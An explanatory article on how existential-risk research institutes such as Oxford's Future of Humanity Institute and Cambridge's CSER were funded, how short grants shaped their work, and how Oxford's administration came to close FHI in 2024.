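# How existential-risk research institutes are funded, and how they sought the confidence of scientists

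## What existential-risk institutes are and how research like theirs is paid for

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since 2000 a few small research groups have made such risks their main subject, some inside universities and some as independent charities. They study nuclear war, engineered diseases and, above all, artificial intelligence. Most of their income has come from grants and gifts that last a few years. They have worked beside scientists who often doubted that the subject was serious.

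The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, gave the term its usual meaning, a risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style empire that nobody could ever overthrow would meet this definition, but one that lasted ten years would not, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it. Not everyone in the field defines the term so broadly. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a page that invites donations, mentions only threats to the existence of the whole species.

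Bostrom's list of dangers already included people building a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than they are, and giving it the wrong goals by mistake. AI safety is research on keeping AI systems, including such machines, from causing serious harm.

Work of this kind has no natural customer. A drug company can sell pills to the people who need them, but lowering the chance of extinction benefits everybody, including those who paid nothing. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it. Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that even a large nation would capture only a small part of the value of its own efforts, and even a world government would capture only the part that goes to people now alive. Future generations would pay vast sums for a little more safety today, but they have no way to do so.

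The public-goods argument explains the lack of market funding better than the lack of government funding, since governments routinely pay for public goods such as defence and basic science. Bostrom's other reasons help explain the lack of government funding: the subject cuts across disciplines, the largest risks can't be studied with ready-made scientific methods, and basic questions about how to reason about them remain open.

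Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the arithmetic that draws many people to it. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, is then worth a hundred million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that a life that never begins is a loss in the same way as a life cut short. Bostrom adopts this as a simplifying assumption, but many people reject it. They can still want existential-risk research, since extinction would kill the living too, but they lose this reason for ranking it above nearly everything else.

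Much of the field's money and staff has come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's institute, is one example of this overlap. The New Republic's *Apocalypse Soon*, a 2014 portrait of the field, describes him as a founder of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to fight poverty. He gave away everything he earned above $32,000. Ord told the magazine that he saw research on extinction as another way to help people, in this case future generations.

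### Four institutes

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it became part of the university's Faculty of Philosophy. Philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists worked there on questions ranging from extinction to the ethics of human enhancement. It closed in April 2024, after the faculty declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

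The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) opened at Cambridge in 2012. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* lists the centre's founders as the philosopher Huw Price, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had co-founded Skype. CSER says it studies biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk in general.

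The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, is a non-profit that is not part of a university. According to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013. For years its mission was to make general-purpose AI systems safer by developing formal tools for designing and analysing them.

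The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2014, and its founders included the physicist Max Tegmark and Tallinn. It is an independent charity that organises conferences on AI and, unlike the other three institutes, makes grants. Researchers at FHI received $1.8 million from its first round of grants in 2015.

### Where research money comes from

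A science funder, such as a national research council, decides what to pay for mainly on the advice of scientists, while a philanthropic funder, whether a foundation or a single rich person, chooses what to fund by its own criteria. The table adds the other usual sources. It describes common practice, but individual agreements vary considerably.

| Route | Who decides | How long the money lasts | What it may pay for |
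|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment (invested capital; the institute spends the yield) | The donor at the start, trustees afterwards | Indefinitely | Whatever the founding deed allows, often broad |
| University budget | The university and its faculties | Renewed yearly, in practice often for decades | Teaching and permanent posts, mostly in established subjects |
| Research-council grant | Panels of scientists who rank rival proposals | Usually three to five years | The project in the proposal |
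| Charity grant | The foundation's staff and board, with or without outside reviewers | Usually one to five years | One project, or the institute's general costs |
| Private gift | The donor | Once, or while the donor stays interested | Anything from a single post to whatever the director chooses |
| Contract work | The client, often a ministry or agency | Until delivery | The analysis the client ordered |
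| Company money | The company's managers | While the company sees a use for it | Usually a problem the company has |

FHI drew on several of these, beginning with a private gift. In 2005 the computer scientist and futurologist James Martin gave Oxford $150 million to set up a school for research on the problems of the century, and a small portion went to Bostrom. Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that this seed grant was enough to support a few people for three years.

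Public money came with more conditions. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, describes its first major project, a study of human enhancement that the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. The staff had to produce "deliverables", outputs agreed in advance, but they kept some time for the questions they actually cared about. The European Research Council later awarded €2 million for a project on making decisions under radical uncertainty.

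The reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research between 2013 and 2016 because it had noticed that insurers everywhere relied on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe, so one error might bankrupt many of them at once. That risk is a long way from human extinction, and Sandberg concedes that the work was useful but not a natural fit.

The institute's most important funder was eventually a foundation, Open Philanthropy, which is the field's largest philanthropic funder and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Sandberg describes its support as generous and unrestricted, and says it let the institute expand in the ways its staff thought would matter most.

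### A small budget

Research grants, gifts, contracts and company payments are all soft money, meaning income that ends, unlike an endowment or a permanent university budget. For example, a hypothetical institute inside a university, funded by soft money, might employ five researchers and one administrator and hold £200,000 in reserve.

| Yearly costs | | Yearly income | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six salaries, with pensions and taxes | £420,000 | Foundation grant for AI safety (three years) | £300,000 |
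| Travel, workshops, computing | £60,000 | Research-council grant for a study of pandemics (three years) | £180,000 |
| Overhead, at 25% of the costs above | £120,000 | Private gifts without conditions | £120,000 |
| Total | £600,000 | Total | £600,000 |

The books balance, but the institute is still in a weak position because four-fifths of its income is restricted, meaning it can be spent only on a stated purpose. If the pandemic researcher resigns, the director cannot use her salary to hire an AI researcher. Only the gifts are unrestricted, and they have to pay for the administrator, who costs £87,500 with overhead, because neither grant does. That leaves £32,500 for travel, a new idea or an emergency.

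Overhead is the share of a grant that pays for the host's buildings and administration, and funders often dislike paying it. Of the foundation's £300,000, £240,000 covers research costs and £60,000 goes to the university. If the foundation will pay overhead of only 10% of research costs, its grant shrinks to £264,000 while the university's charge stays the same. The institute then has to find the missing £36,000, which is more than all the free money it had left.

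At the end of the third year both grants stop. Runway is how long an institute can operate on its reserves if no new income arrives. With £200,000 in reserve and costs of £50,000 a month, this institute has a runway of four months. If the gifts continue, the reserves last five months. The bank balance may be larger than the reserves. If the foundation had paid £300,000 in advance, the account would hold £500,000, but the director could still spend only £200,000 on keeping the institute open.

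Grant funding affects staff through fixed-term contracts. An institute that cannot promise salaries beyond a grant hires researchers only until the grant ends. Sensible researchers start looking for other jobs well before then, so the institute may lose them while it can still pay them. Sandberg partly defends the practice. He says FHI offered contracts of two or three years because dismissing anyone at Oxford was close to impossible, and short contracts let it take chances on unusual people. He estimates that perhaps 30% received an extension. But he concludes that long-term funding with fewer restrictions on topic is worth more than large sums.

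An endowment would secure an institute's funding, but if trustees spend 4% of the capital each year, covering annual costs of £600,000 takes £15 million up front, or twenty-five years' costs. A donor who expects the danger to arrive within a decade or two has little reason to fund an institute permanently, and could use the same sum to run several such institutes until then.

### Solvency and belief

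Existential-risk institutes have had two persistent problems, staying solvent and getting scientists to believe them. Scientists' opinions matter because science funders rely on them and universities listen to them too. Sandberg says academic funders like to see prestige, a track record, a clear target and a clear disciplinary home. FHI started with none of these. A new group needs money to build a track record, but funders who want a track record will not provide that money.

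A research subject has legitimacy when scientists and funders accept it as a proper one to study, whether or not they share its conclusions. A reviewer can think extinction by AI very unlikely and still vote to fund a good study of it. Even this acceptance is hard to win for existential risk. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that estimates of 10 to 20% for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question, but he acknowledged that these estimates rest heavily on subjective judgement. He told The New Republic in 2014 that serious researchers might avoid the field for fear of being taken for crackpots.

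A rich donor can fund an institute without the institute having to convince reviewers. MIRI, which has no university behind it, had received over $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022. Winning over reviewers also has a drawback, which Bostrom saw early. He feared that if research funding grew, too much of it would go to minor risks that an established discipline already knew how to study, while the largest risks remained neglected.

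## Living from grant to grant: the finances of the Oxford and Cambridge institutes

The Oxford Martin School, founded with a gift from James Martin, extended FHI's first grant beyond the planned three years. According to Sandberg's figures, the school gave FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or about £200,000 a year. In its early years FHI could employ only three researchers besides its director.

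The European Union's enhancement project and later the research for Amlin filled gaps in funding. In 2011 the Martin School agreed to a second grant of £1.2 million, for a programme on the long-range effects of technology, and a private donor added £225,000. Other private donors gave a total of £760,000 before 2016.

| Funder | Awarded | Amount | Term | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 2005 | £1.3 million, with extensions | Three years at first, extended to 2012 | Long-term questions, with some relevance to policy |
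| European Union | 2006 | A share of a larger project | 2006 to 2008 | Agreed outputs on human enhancement |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2011 | £1.2 million, plus £225,000 from a private donor | 2012 to 2014 | Research on long-range technological change |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Varied | Some gifts free of conditions, at least one for a named post |
| Amlin | 2013 | £0.9 million | To 2016 | Research on errors that insurers' models share |
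| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1,620,452 | None stated | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13,428,434 | Three years | £6 million up front, the rest for recruiting staff |

Sandberg divides FHI's income from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums in the table fit those shares. His breakdown leaves out the European Union's money and later awards from the European Research Council, the Leverhulme Trust and FLI, so the school's actual share was a little under 60%.

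These grants ended at around the same time. *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014* (Beckstead, 2014) records the institutes' finances that spring. Ó hÉigeartaigh managed FHI from day to day and was about to move most of his time to CSER. Beckstead was a research fellow at FHI, and he warned readers that he was probably lenient towards it. An institute that wants donations also has a reason to look poor. But most of the answers give sums and dates that a donor could check.

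FHI was spending about £700,000 a year on nine researchers, two project managers and an administrator. More than four-fifths of the money came from two projects, evidently the Martin School's technology programme and the Amlin work. One would end in August 2015 and the other in April 2016, and FHI had no guaranteed grant income after that. The project ending in August 2015 covered Bostrom's salary and the costs of visitors, workshops and the website. Reserves and other unrestricted money came to about £100,000, which would have lasted seven weeks if all income had stopped.

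In September 2014 FHI asked the public for help. A staff member explained in *The Future of Humanity Institute could make use of your money* that a place in an ancient university did not guarantee funding or long-term stability, although many people had assumed it did.

### What short grants did to the institute

Because grants were short, staff contracts were short too. In 2012 the FHI researcher Stuart Armstrong, commenting on Maxwell's LessWrong forum post *Room for more funding at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2012), said that with more money he would hire more people and put existing staff on longer contracts. He would also free them from writing grant applications or "slavishly following the requirements of the grants they currently are on".

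New grants also did not reliably start when old ones ended. Maxwell reported that, around the time of that discussion, FHI was paying Armstrong and Sandberg from unrestricted funds until it could find grants for them. Paying two researchers between grants later drained the reserves, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that such gaps came up quite often. He wanted about £50,000 more to cover them.

That sum would not have paid for one researcher for a year. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the basic cost at around £55,000, which covered salary, pension, national insurance, rent and an £8,000 charge for the university's infrastructure. Travel, workshops and a share of the administrators' time brought it to about £77,000. If a research council funded the post, Oxford also required "full economic costing", a form of overhead that considerably raised the cost. The university usually waived this for philanthropically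 funded posts, so a donation paid for more research than a council grant of the same size.

The shortage of money also kept FHI from hiring people it wanted. In late 2012 it advertised a post and found four applicants it would have liked to employ, but it could afford only one. It hired a second a year later, and another project took a third within a couple of months. Beckstead suspected that FHI had at some point been unable to afford him, and perhaps also Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later ran its training programme for young researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought well of the project that took the third applicant, so the field lost less than FHI did, but he said FHI lost a few years of valuable research.

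Every grant also brings an application, reports and meetings with the funder. FHI had two project managers, half of an administrator's time and half of a personal assistant's to support sixteen researchers and regular collaborators. Ó hÉigeartaigh saw keeping management and funder meetings away from Bostrom, whose research was FHI's strongest claim to funding, as one of his main tasks. When asked what he would do with another £600,000, he put managers and assistants first, ahead of new researchers.

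FHI's existing grants also determined much of what it studied. Bostrom could work almost entirely on whatever he thought most important, and so could Daniel Dewey, an AI safety researcher whose fellowship came from a single donor, Alexander Tamas. Ó hÉigeartaigh said the others could largely do the same, but under "fairly substantial constraints from institutional funders". Armstrong thought that without such constraints, researchers would probably focus more on the dangers of AI.

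FHI's staff of about four still published 40 journal papers and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, by Sandberg's count. He concedes that a fair amount of this output may have served the grants rather than the institute's purpose. According to a colleague he quotes, FHI had too few unrestricted gifts, so it sought academic funding and did less relevant work to get it. Potential donors might then see that work and decide not to give, prolonging the shortage.

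### The 2017 grant and the length of the runway

By early 2017 FHI's income and spending had both reached about £1 million a year. Most of the income came from academic grants that were hard to predict. That March, Open Philanthropy gave it £1,620,452. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), FHI planned to add £1 million of this to its unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on junior staff.

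The runway is the reserves divided by the monthly shortfall. If several grants ended together and left FHI £75,000 short every month (an assumed figure, equal to nine-tenths of its spending at the time), the old reserves would last 327,000 ÷ 75,000 = 4.4 months, and the new ones 1,327,000 ÷ 75,000 = 17.7 months. The result depends heavily on the shortfall, so the table also includes a milder case and the worst case.

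| Assumed monthly shortfall | Runway with £327,000 | Runway with £1,327,000 |
|---|---|---|
| £42,000 (half of all income stops) | 7.8 months | 31.6 months |
| £75,000 (nine-tenths stops) | 4.4 months | 17.7 months |
| £83,000 (all income stops) | 3.9 months | 16.0 months |

Applying for a large grant can easily take half a year. In 2014 CSER planned to apply to a foundation for £1.5 million in late May and expected an answer in November. An institute with enough money for 4.4 months would run out before the answer came, while one with enough for 17.7 months could be turned down, apply again and wait for a second answer.

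The reserves could also be useful even if unspent. Open Philanthropy expected them to let FHI offer jobs that did not depend on a pending grant, and promise existing staff a salary if one grant ended before the next began. FHI had lacked the money for this in 2012 and 2014.

The foundation had reservations. Beckstead, who had moved there from FHI, investigated the grant and thought that a substantial part of FHI's most important work came from Bostrom. Bostrom already had funding from elsewhere and gave junior researchers fairly little guidance. Extra money might therefore achieve much less per pound than the money FHI already had, even though a large reserve makes an institute safer.

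### £13.4 million, if FHI could hire

In July 2018, Open Philanthropy nevertheless went much further. Its second notice titled *Future of Humanity Institute* describes a set of awards worth up to £13,428,434 over three years. The largest parts were for Cotton-Barratt's training programme, research on biosecurity and a programme on the governance of AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), the donors committed £6 million up front and earmarked further funds for recruiting staff. It was the largest donation Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had ever received.

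Sandberg calls the foundation's support unrestricted, which describes the 2017 grant well but the 2018 award only loosely. FHI had plenty of freedom within each programme, but the foundation had specified the programmes, and more than half of the maximum sum depended on finding people to work in them.

A donor has good reason to pay this way, since it avoids funding salaries for people who never start. An institute inside a university, however, doesn't control its own hiring. FHI could choose a candidate, but the faculty had to process the appointment. Sandberg reports that the faculty had little administrative capacity and later froze hiring, so a large part of the award remained unspent.

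Open Philanthropy may not have paid out all of that money. It revised its total commitment several times, most recently in January 2021, to $12,250,810. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about £9.4 million, or 70% of the maximum.

In 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that if £2 million arrived at short notice, FHI would start to run short of suitable people, but that a more systematic search could easily fix this. In 2018 nearly seven times as much was on offer. FHI did find many applicants too narrow in their interests, and set up the training programme for that reason, but according to Sandberg the money went unspent because of the hiring process.

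Open Philanthropy's 2018 award still changed the scale of the institute, which grew from 12 staff in 2014 to around 40 at its peak just before the pandemic. But FHI again had one dominant funder, now Open Philanthropy instead of the Martin School. The award covered the training programme only until 2021, so FHI soon had to ask for more money. Open Philanthropy then gave another $3,121,861 to support early-career researchers for two more years.

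By June 2022, Asterisk reports, FHI's staff had fallen back to its 2017 number. Yet by July of that year FHI had received over $20 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. In 2014 FHI had lacked the money to hire people it wanted, but by the early 2020s it had money for staff and was not allowed to hire them.

### Cambridge's slower start

CSER's well-known founders, Price, Rees and Tallinn, announced it in November 2012 without a physical centre or any long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* (2013). Price then approached FHI about applying for academic grants together.

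Nearly a year and a half after the announcement, CSER still had no research programme. It had received £60,000 from Tallinn and a further £24,000, and had been promised £50,000 a year, which it expected to last three years. That was £20,000 a year too little to employ one postdoctoral researcher. A large bid to the European Research Council had narrowly failed, and Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead that the centre's top priority was to raise enough money to begin research. In the meantime the founders, who all had other full-time jobs, advised policymakers and organised workshops.

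Small gifts could still help to attract larger ones. One interested foundation typically paid half the cost of a project and left the applicant to find the rest. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the quickest way to launch the centre properly might be for CSER to cover half of the first year's cost from its donations. A gift of £50,000 might bring in another £50,000.

Project grants eventually paid for research staff. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private foundation, supported a broad study of biological, environmental and AI risks, which it describes in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*. It later funded a second project, *A Science of Global Risk*. CSER told its supporters in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* that it had recruited three people for this project. These grants were restricted, like FHI's early ones, but their subjects were much closer to CSER's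 purpose than insurance models were to FHI's.

CSER then won a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, a charity that supports research at Cambridge, and philanthropists matched it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote in *Fundraising Success* that this money, together with new and renewed grants, would fund the centre from 2019 to 2024. They saw it as the point when CSER went from being a start-up to an established part of the university. They also thanked nine other backers by name, including an environmental foundation, an investment firm and several donors to AI safety. Having many funders gives some protection if one leaves, though how much depends on the size of each gift. It also means more applications and reports for the same amount of money.

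The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave CSER $1 million, which allowed it to fund a director for a full five years. FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023) states that CSER could not have recruited a director without this support. If so, Cambridge was still not paying for the director of one of its own research centres eleven years after the founders announced it.

Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, became director in July 2023. By May 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed Sonja Amadae as director.

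### CSER in 2026

CSER is now one of three centres within Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in November 2023. The institute's *About* page says that putting the centres in one place helps them collaborate. It may also save money, since CSER's staff list of January 2025 includes people who worked for both the centre and the institute. A small centre can share a manager with the other centres instead of finding a grant to pay for one.

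The Cambridge institute also teaches. In September 2026, the university opened applications for the October 2027 class of its master's degree in Global Risk and Resilience. Students learn how to study global catastrophic and existential risks and how governments might reduce them. The university also offers a doctorate in the subject, and the Centre for Science and Policy's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)* lists an assistant professor in it. Universities often pay for such teaching posts from their own budgets, a source of money few existential-risk researchers have been able to count on.

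Tuition fees could give the centre a steadier income, but probably not a large one. As a rough guide, the University of Cambridge's *Fees and funding* lists another master's degree, in population health sciences, at £15,672 a year for home students and £43,296 for international students from October 2026. At those rates, five home and five international students would pay about £295,000 in total.

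If, purely for illustration, the university passed on half of this, CSER would receive about £147,000 a year, enough for roughly two researchers at FHI's full cost in 2014 and fewer at today's salaries. This money would come in every year without a new grant application. But the five international students would supply almost three-quarters of it, so it would fall sharply in a bad year for overseas recruitment.

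CSER still relies on gifts. Cambridge continues to ask the public to donate to it, and the centre says in *Support us* that none of its work would be possible without donors. CSER is more secure than it was in 2014, when it could not quite afford one researcher. Its teaching and its place in a larger institute also tie it more closely to the university than a project grant could.

### What stability costs

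An endowed post is the most secure arrangement. At FHI's full cost of £77,000 a year per researcher, endowing one post takes about £1.9 million if trustees again spend 4% of the capital annually. The £6 million that came up front in 2018 would have endowed three researchers, and the entire £13.4 million would have endowed seven, in an institute that grew to about 40 people.

An endowment usually fixes the subject of research as well. In its first years FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. By 2010 its staff had begun to think that this mattered less than catastrophic risks and AI, and most of them stopped working on it. If a donor had endowed three posts in enhancement ethics in 2006, the money would still be paying for research that FHI had decided was not the most important. A broader deed would avoid this, but the donor would have to trust later trustees to interpret it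 well.

Teaching can bring an institute income, but researchers then have to spend time preparing classes, marking work and supervising students. FHI's researchers had no obligation to teach, and Bostrom considered this freedom one of the main things he could offer them. Teaching also requires a subject settled enough to set exams on, which is awkward in a field whose researchers still disagree about its basic methods. But writing a syllabus forces researchers to work out what they can defend to outsiders, and the graduates may later join the field.

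Longer grants have fewer drawbacks. A five-year grant lets an institute offer a five-year contract and requires fewer applications than two shorter grants. But the money still runs out, and if the grant pays for a narrow project that turns out badly, the institute is committed to that project for longer. Unrestricted reserves give the director the most freedom, but they require a funder who is happy to let a large sum sit in an account, and FHI took twelve years to find one.

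Sandberg regrets that FHI closed and thinks it could have achieved far more. But he also warns that long-lived organisations can lose sight of their mission and keep absorbing money that newer groups could use better. He takes some comfort that FHI closed before that could happen.

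## How Oxford's administration closed the Future of Humanity Institute

In its last years FHI had money it could not spend and offers of more. It closed anyway because an institute inside a university is usually not a separate legal entity. The university accepts its grants, employs its staff and pays if something goes wrong. A donor's offer needs several approvals before it can fund research, and an official can block any of them by refusing or by taking too long.

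### The approvals behind a grant

A university first has to accept the grant, and it usually asks where the money comes from, what the donor expects in return and whether the grant covers overhead. The department that houses the institute then opens an account and releases the money. Sandberg reports that FHI needed 308 emails to get one small grant into its account after both the funder and the university had approved it. One of FHI's administrators jokingly made this a unit of work called "the Oxford".

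If each email takes five minutes, one Oxford is about 26 hours of work. If an administrator costs £30 an hour, that is about £770, which is trivial for a £1 million grant but more than a third of a £2,000 gift. Small gifts often have the fewest conditions, so an institute loses some of its most flexible money if they become too much trouble to accept.

Once the institute has the money, it can advertise a post, but the university sets the pay scale and approves the appointment. In FHI's early years, faculty members from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so candidates needed work that outsiders could follow. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy but wanted to hire computer scientists and biologists, and Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. He adds that rules favouring conventional academic careers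 kept FHI from hiring some people from under-represented groups. A former team member told the journalist Ough (2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*) that FHI once lost a recruit because the faculty moved too slowly.

An institute may also need approval for how it spends its money. Jan Kulveit, who worked at FHI from 2018 to 2023, led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19 in the first wave of the pandemic. According to Sandberg, it reached 10,000 users a day and provided analysis for officials from several governments. Kulveit wanted to expand it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, which could warn of a second wave. A philanthropic funder offered the money, but the expansion never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have paid software engineers from outside Oxford.

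Kulveit told Ough that universities process grants more slowly than a crisis unfolds, and he worried that the same would be true of other risks FHI studied. Nobody can know whether governments would have acted on his forecasts. But a forecast of a second wave is little use after the wave, so late approval would have been almost as bad for this project as a refusal.

The university had reasons for some of its caution. According to Asterisk, FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty with the monthly bill. Staff also travelled without risk assessments and used Gmail instead of the university's email system. These were minor offences, but the university has to deal with the consequences if a researcher has an accident abroad or loses confidential data. The 308 emails about a grant that the university had already approved are harder to justify.

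### From the largest grant to closure

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | Chris Timpson becomes chair of the Faculty of Philosophy; FHI wins its largest award and starts its Research Scholars Programme |
| 2019 | FHI's staff discuss the possibility of a hiring freeze |
| Late 2020 | A freeze on hiring and fundraising begins |
| 2021 | FHI's largest team leaves the university; Owen Cotton-Barratt resigns in August |
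| June 2022 | FHI's staff is back to its 2017 number |
| Late 2022 | The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapses, taking with it a major donor to effective altruism |
| January 2023 | Bostrom publishes an offensive email he wrote in 1996, and Oxford suspends him |
| August 2023 | Oxford clears Bostrom, and he returns to work |
| Late 2023 | The faculty decides not to renew the remaining contracts |
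| 16 April 2024 | FHI closes |

Several former staff told Asterisk that relations with the faculty worsened after Timpson became chair. Timpson declined to comment. By 2019, people at FHI were worried enough to brainstorm existential risks to the institute in a shared document, where they could vote on each other's ideas. Many suggested administrative trouble, including a hiring freeze.

The freeze began in late 2020 and stopped FHI from appointing new staff, admitting new research scholars or raising funds, though Oxford occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation. Sandberg says the faculty imposed it, while Asterisk attributes it to the university. Open Philanthropy's later award for early-career researchers went through the university after May 2020, so it either came shortly before the freeze or was one of the exceptions. Either way, the award was of limited use while FHI could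 not admit new research scholars.

A hiring freeze does particular damage to an institute with short contracts, because staff leave as their contracts end, without the university having to dismiss anyone. Suppose 40 people hold three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, so that about 13 end each year. If the institute extends 30% of them, Sandberg's rough estimate for FHI, it loses about nine people a year and has about 21 left after two years.

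FHI's supporters tried to bypass the university. The Future of Humanity Foundation is a charity that exists partly to support FHI's work, according to the Charity Commission's *Future of Humanity Foundation*. Open Charities' *Future Of Humanity Foundation* gives the charity's registration date as 23 November 2020. The charity's founders had already advertised for a chief executive in *Seeking a CEO for new x-risk funding charity in the UK*, and the job would include registering the charity as a visa sponsor. They had therefore probably begun looking for another way to support researchers before the freeze, or just as it started.

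Open Philanthropy also gave $400,000 for FHI's administration and operations through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, a charity that supported several effective-altruism organisations. It gave Effective Ventures another £1.5 million for office space that FHI shared with other groups. Outside funders could pay for administration and office space, but only Oxford could appoint its researchers. University rules still applied to FHI's staff in the shared building, and barred them from using its nap room.

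FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to appeal to the vice-chancellor, the head of the university, to give the institute more autonomy. FHI's staff told Asterisk that the appeal was poorly received. A donor's threat to stop giving is weak when the university has already stopped the institute from raising money. The appeal also risked antagonizing the faculty, whose cooperation FHI still needed for routine paperwork.

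Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Somebody else passed the letter on to the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well-meant but estimated that it set FHI back administratively by about a year.

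The administrators were struggling by then. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, sometimes worked 22 hours a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty lent FHI a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours. That year FHI also lost the ability to update its website.

### The 1996 email and the end of the institute

Bostrom wrote the email at 23 to a mailing list for people interested in using technology to improve human bodies and lifespans. He said he liked blunt, offensive ways of stating things he thought were true. As an example, he wrote that Black people were more stupid than white people, and said he believed it. He also used a racial slur when describing how most people would understand the sentence. By his account, he apologised within 24 hours.

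In January 2023 Bostrom learned that Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement, was about to publish the email, so he published it himself with a new apology. In the apology he called the email disgusting and repudiated it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, and that whether genes contributed to differences between groups was outside his expertise. Some FHI staff disapproved of the apology. Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics motivated longtermism.

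Oxford suspended Bostrom during its investigation and forbade him to contact colleagues or do any work for FHI. Staff could not find out what would happen to the institute, because the university would discuss this only with Bostrom, the director. In August 2023 a representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

During these years senior staff discussed several ways to save FHI. Bostrom could have remained head of research while someone else managed the institute. FHI could also have joined one of Oxford's colleges, left the university or moved to the Faculty of Physics. But staff were reluctant to leave Oxford because they valued the connection with it. The move to physics fell through, and some staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it. Ough reports the suspicion but offers no direct evidence for it.

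In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure the following March, when a university IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. Bostrom told Ough he was relieved, because he had expected the faculty to let FHI slowly dwindle away.

### Competing explanations

Most of the evidence about these years comes from people who worked at FHI. Ough wrote both the Asterisk article and the book, so they count as one account. Asterisk also receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder. Ough sent the university detailed questions, but it replied only with the general statement it had already issued. The faculty's reasons are therefore known mainly through people who disagreed with them. But some of the harshest criticism of FHI also comes from its former staff, who had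 little reason to invent faults in an institute they had helped to build.

Sandberg and Bostrom mainly blame bureaucracy. Bostrom told Asterisk that the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing that person 40 years later, while FHI's research needed to change quickly. This difference in pace explains the slow hiring and the 308 emails, but it can't fully explain the freeze, since FHI had worked in the same faculty for 15 years before the freeze began.

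FHI had grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and most of its people were not philosophers. An institute of 40 people on three-year contracts has to make about nine appointments and four extensions a year to stay the same size, which is a lot of work for an office used to permanent posts. Sandberg himself says the faculty had limited capacity for hiring. FHI's rapid growth began in the year Timpson became chair, so the dates can't separate the effect of a new chair from that of FHI's largest award.

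Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had managed FHI years earlier, puts more of the blame on the institute. He wrote on the EA Forum that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative" during his time there. That was mostly before 2018, so the bad relations cannot have started with Timpson. Cotton-Barratt's letter came after the freeze and cannot have caused it, but the neglect he described had begun earlier.

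Sandberg accepts much of this criticism. In the final report's section on failures, he says that FHI did not invest enough in university politics to form a stable relationship with the faculty, and that it made several serious mistakes by misjudging how other parts of the university would receive a message. He adds that it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew, and delegated badly.

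Carla Cremer, a former research scholar and now a critic of the institute, told Ough that Bostrom led autocratically and overrode signs that things were going wrong. She thought his stubbornness was useful in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute in a difficult political position. The 2019 brainstorm partly supports her, since staff had seen the danger at least a year before the freeze. It is less clear whether FHI could still have repaired the relationship by then.

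One advantage of Bostrom's approach was that he tried to protect researchers from distractions, and FHI pressed them less and less to publish in the traditional way. He also protected his own time and, by all accounts, spent little of it on relations with the faculty. This can work when someone else looks after those relations, but it is dangerous when the university starts to ask what it gets from the institute.

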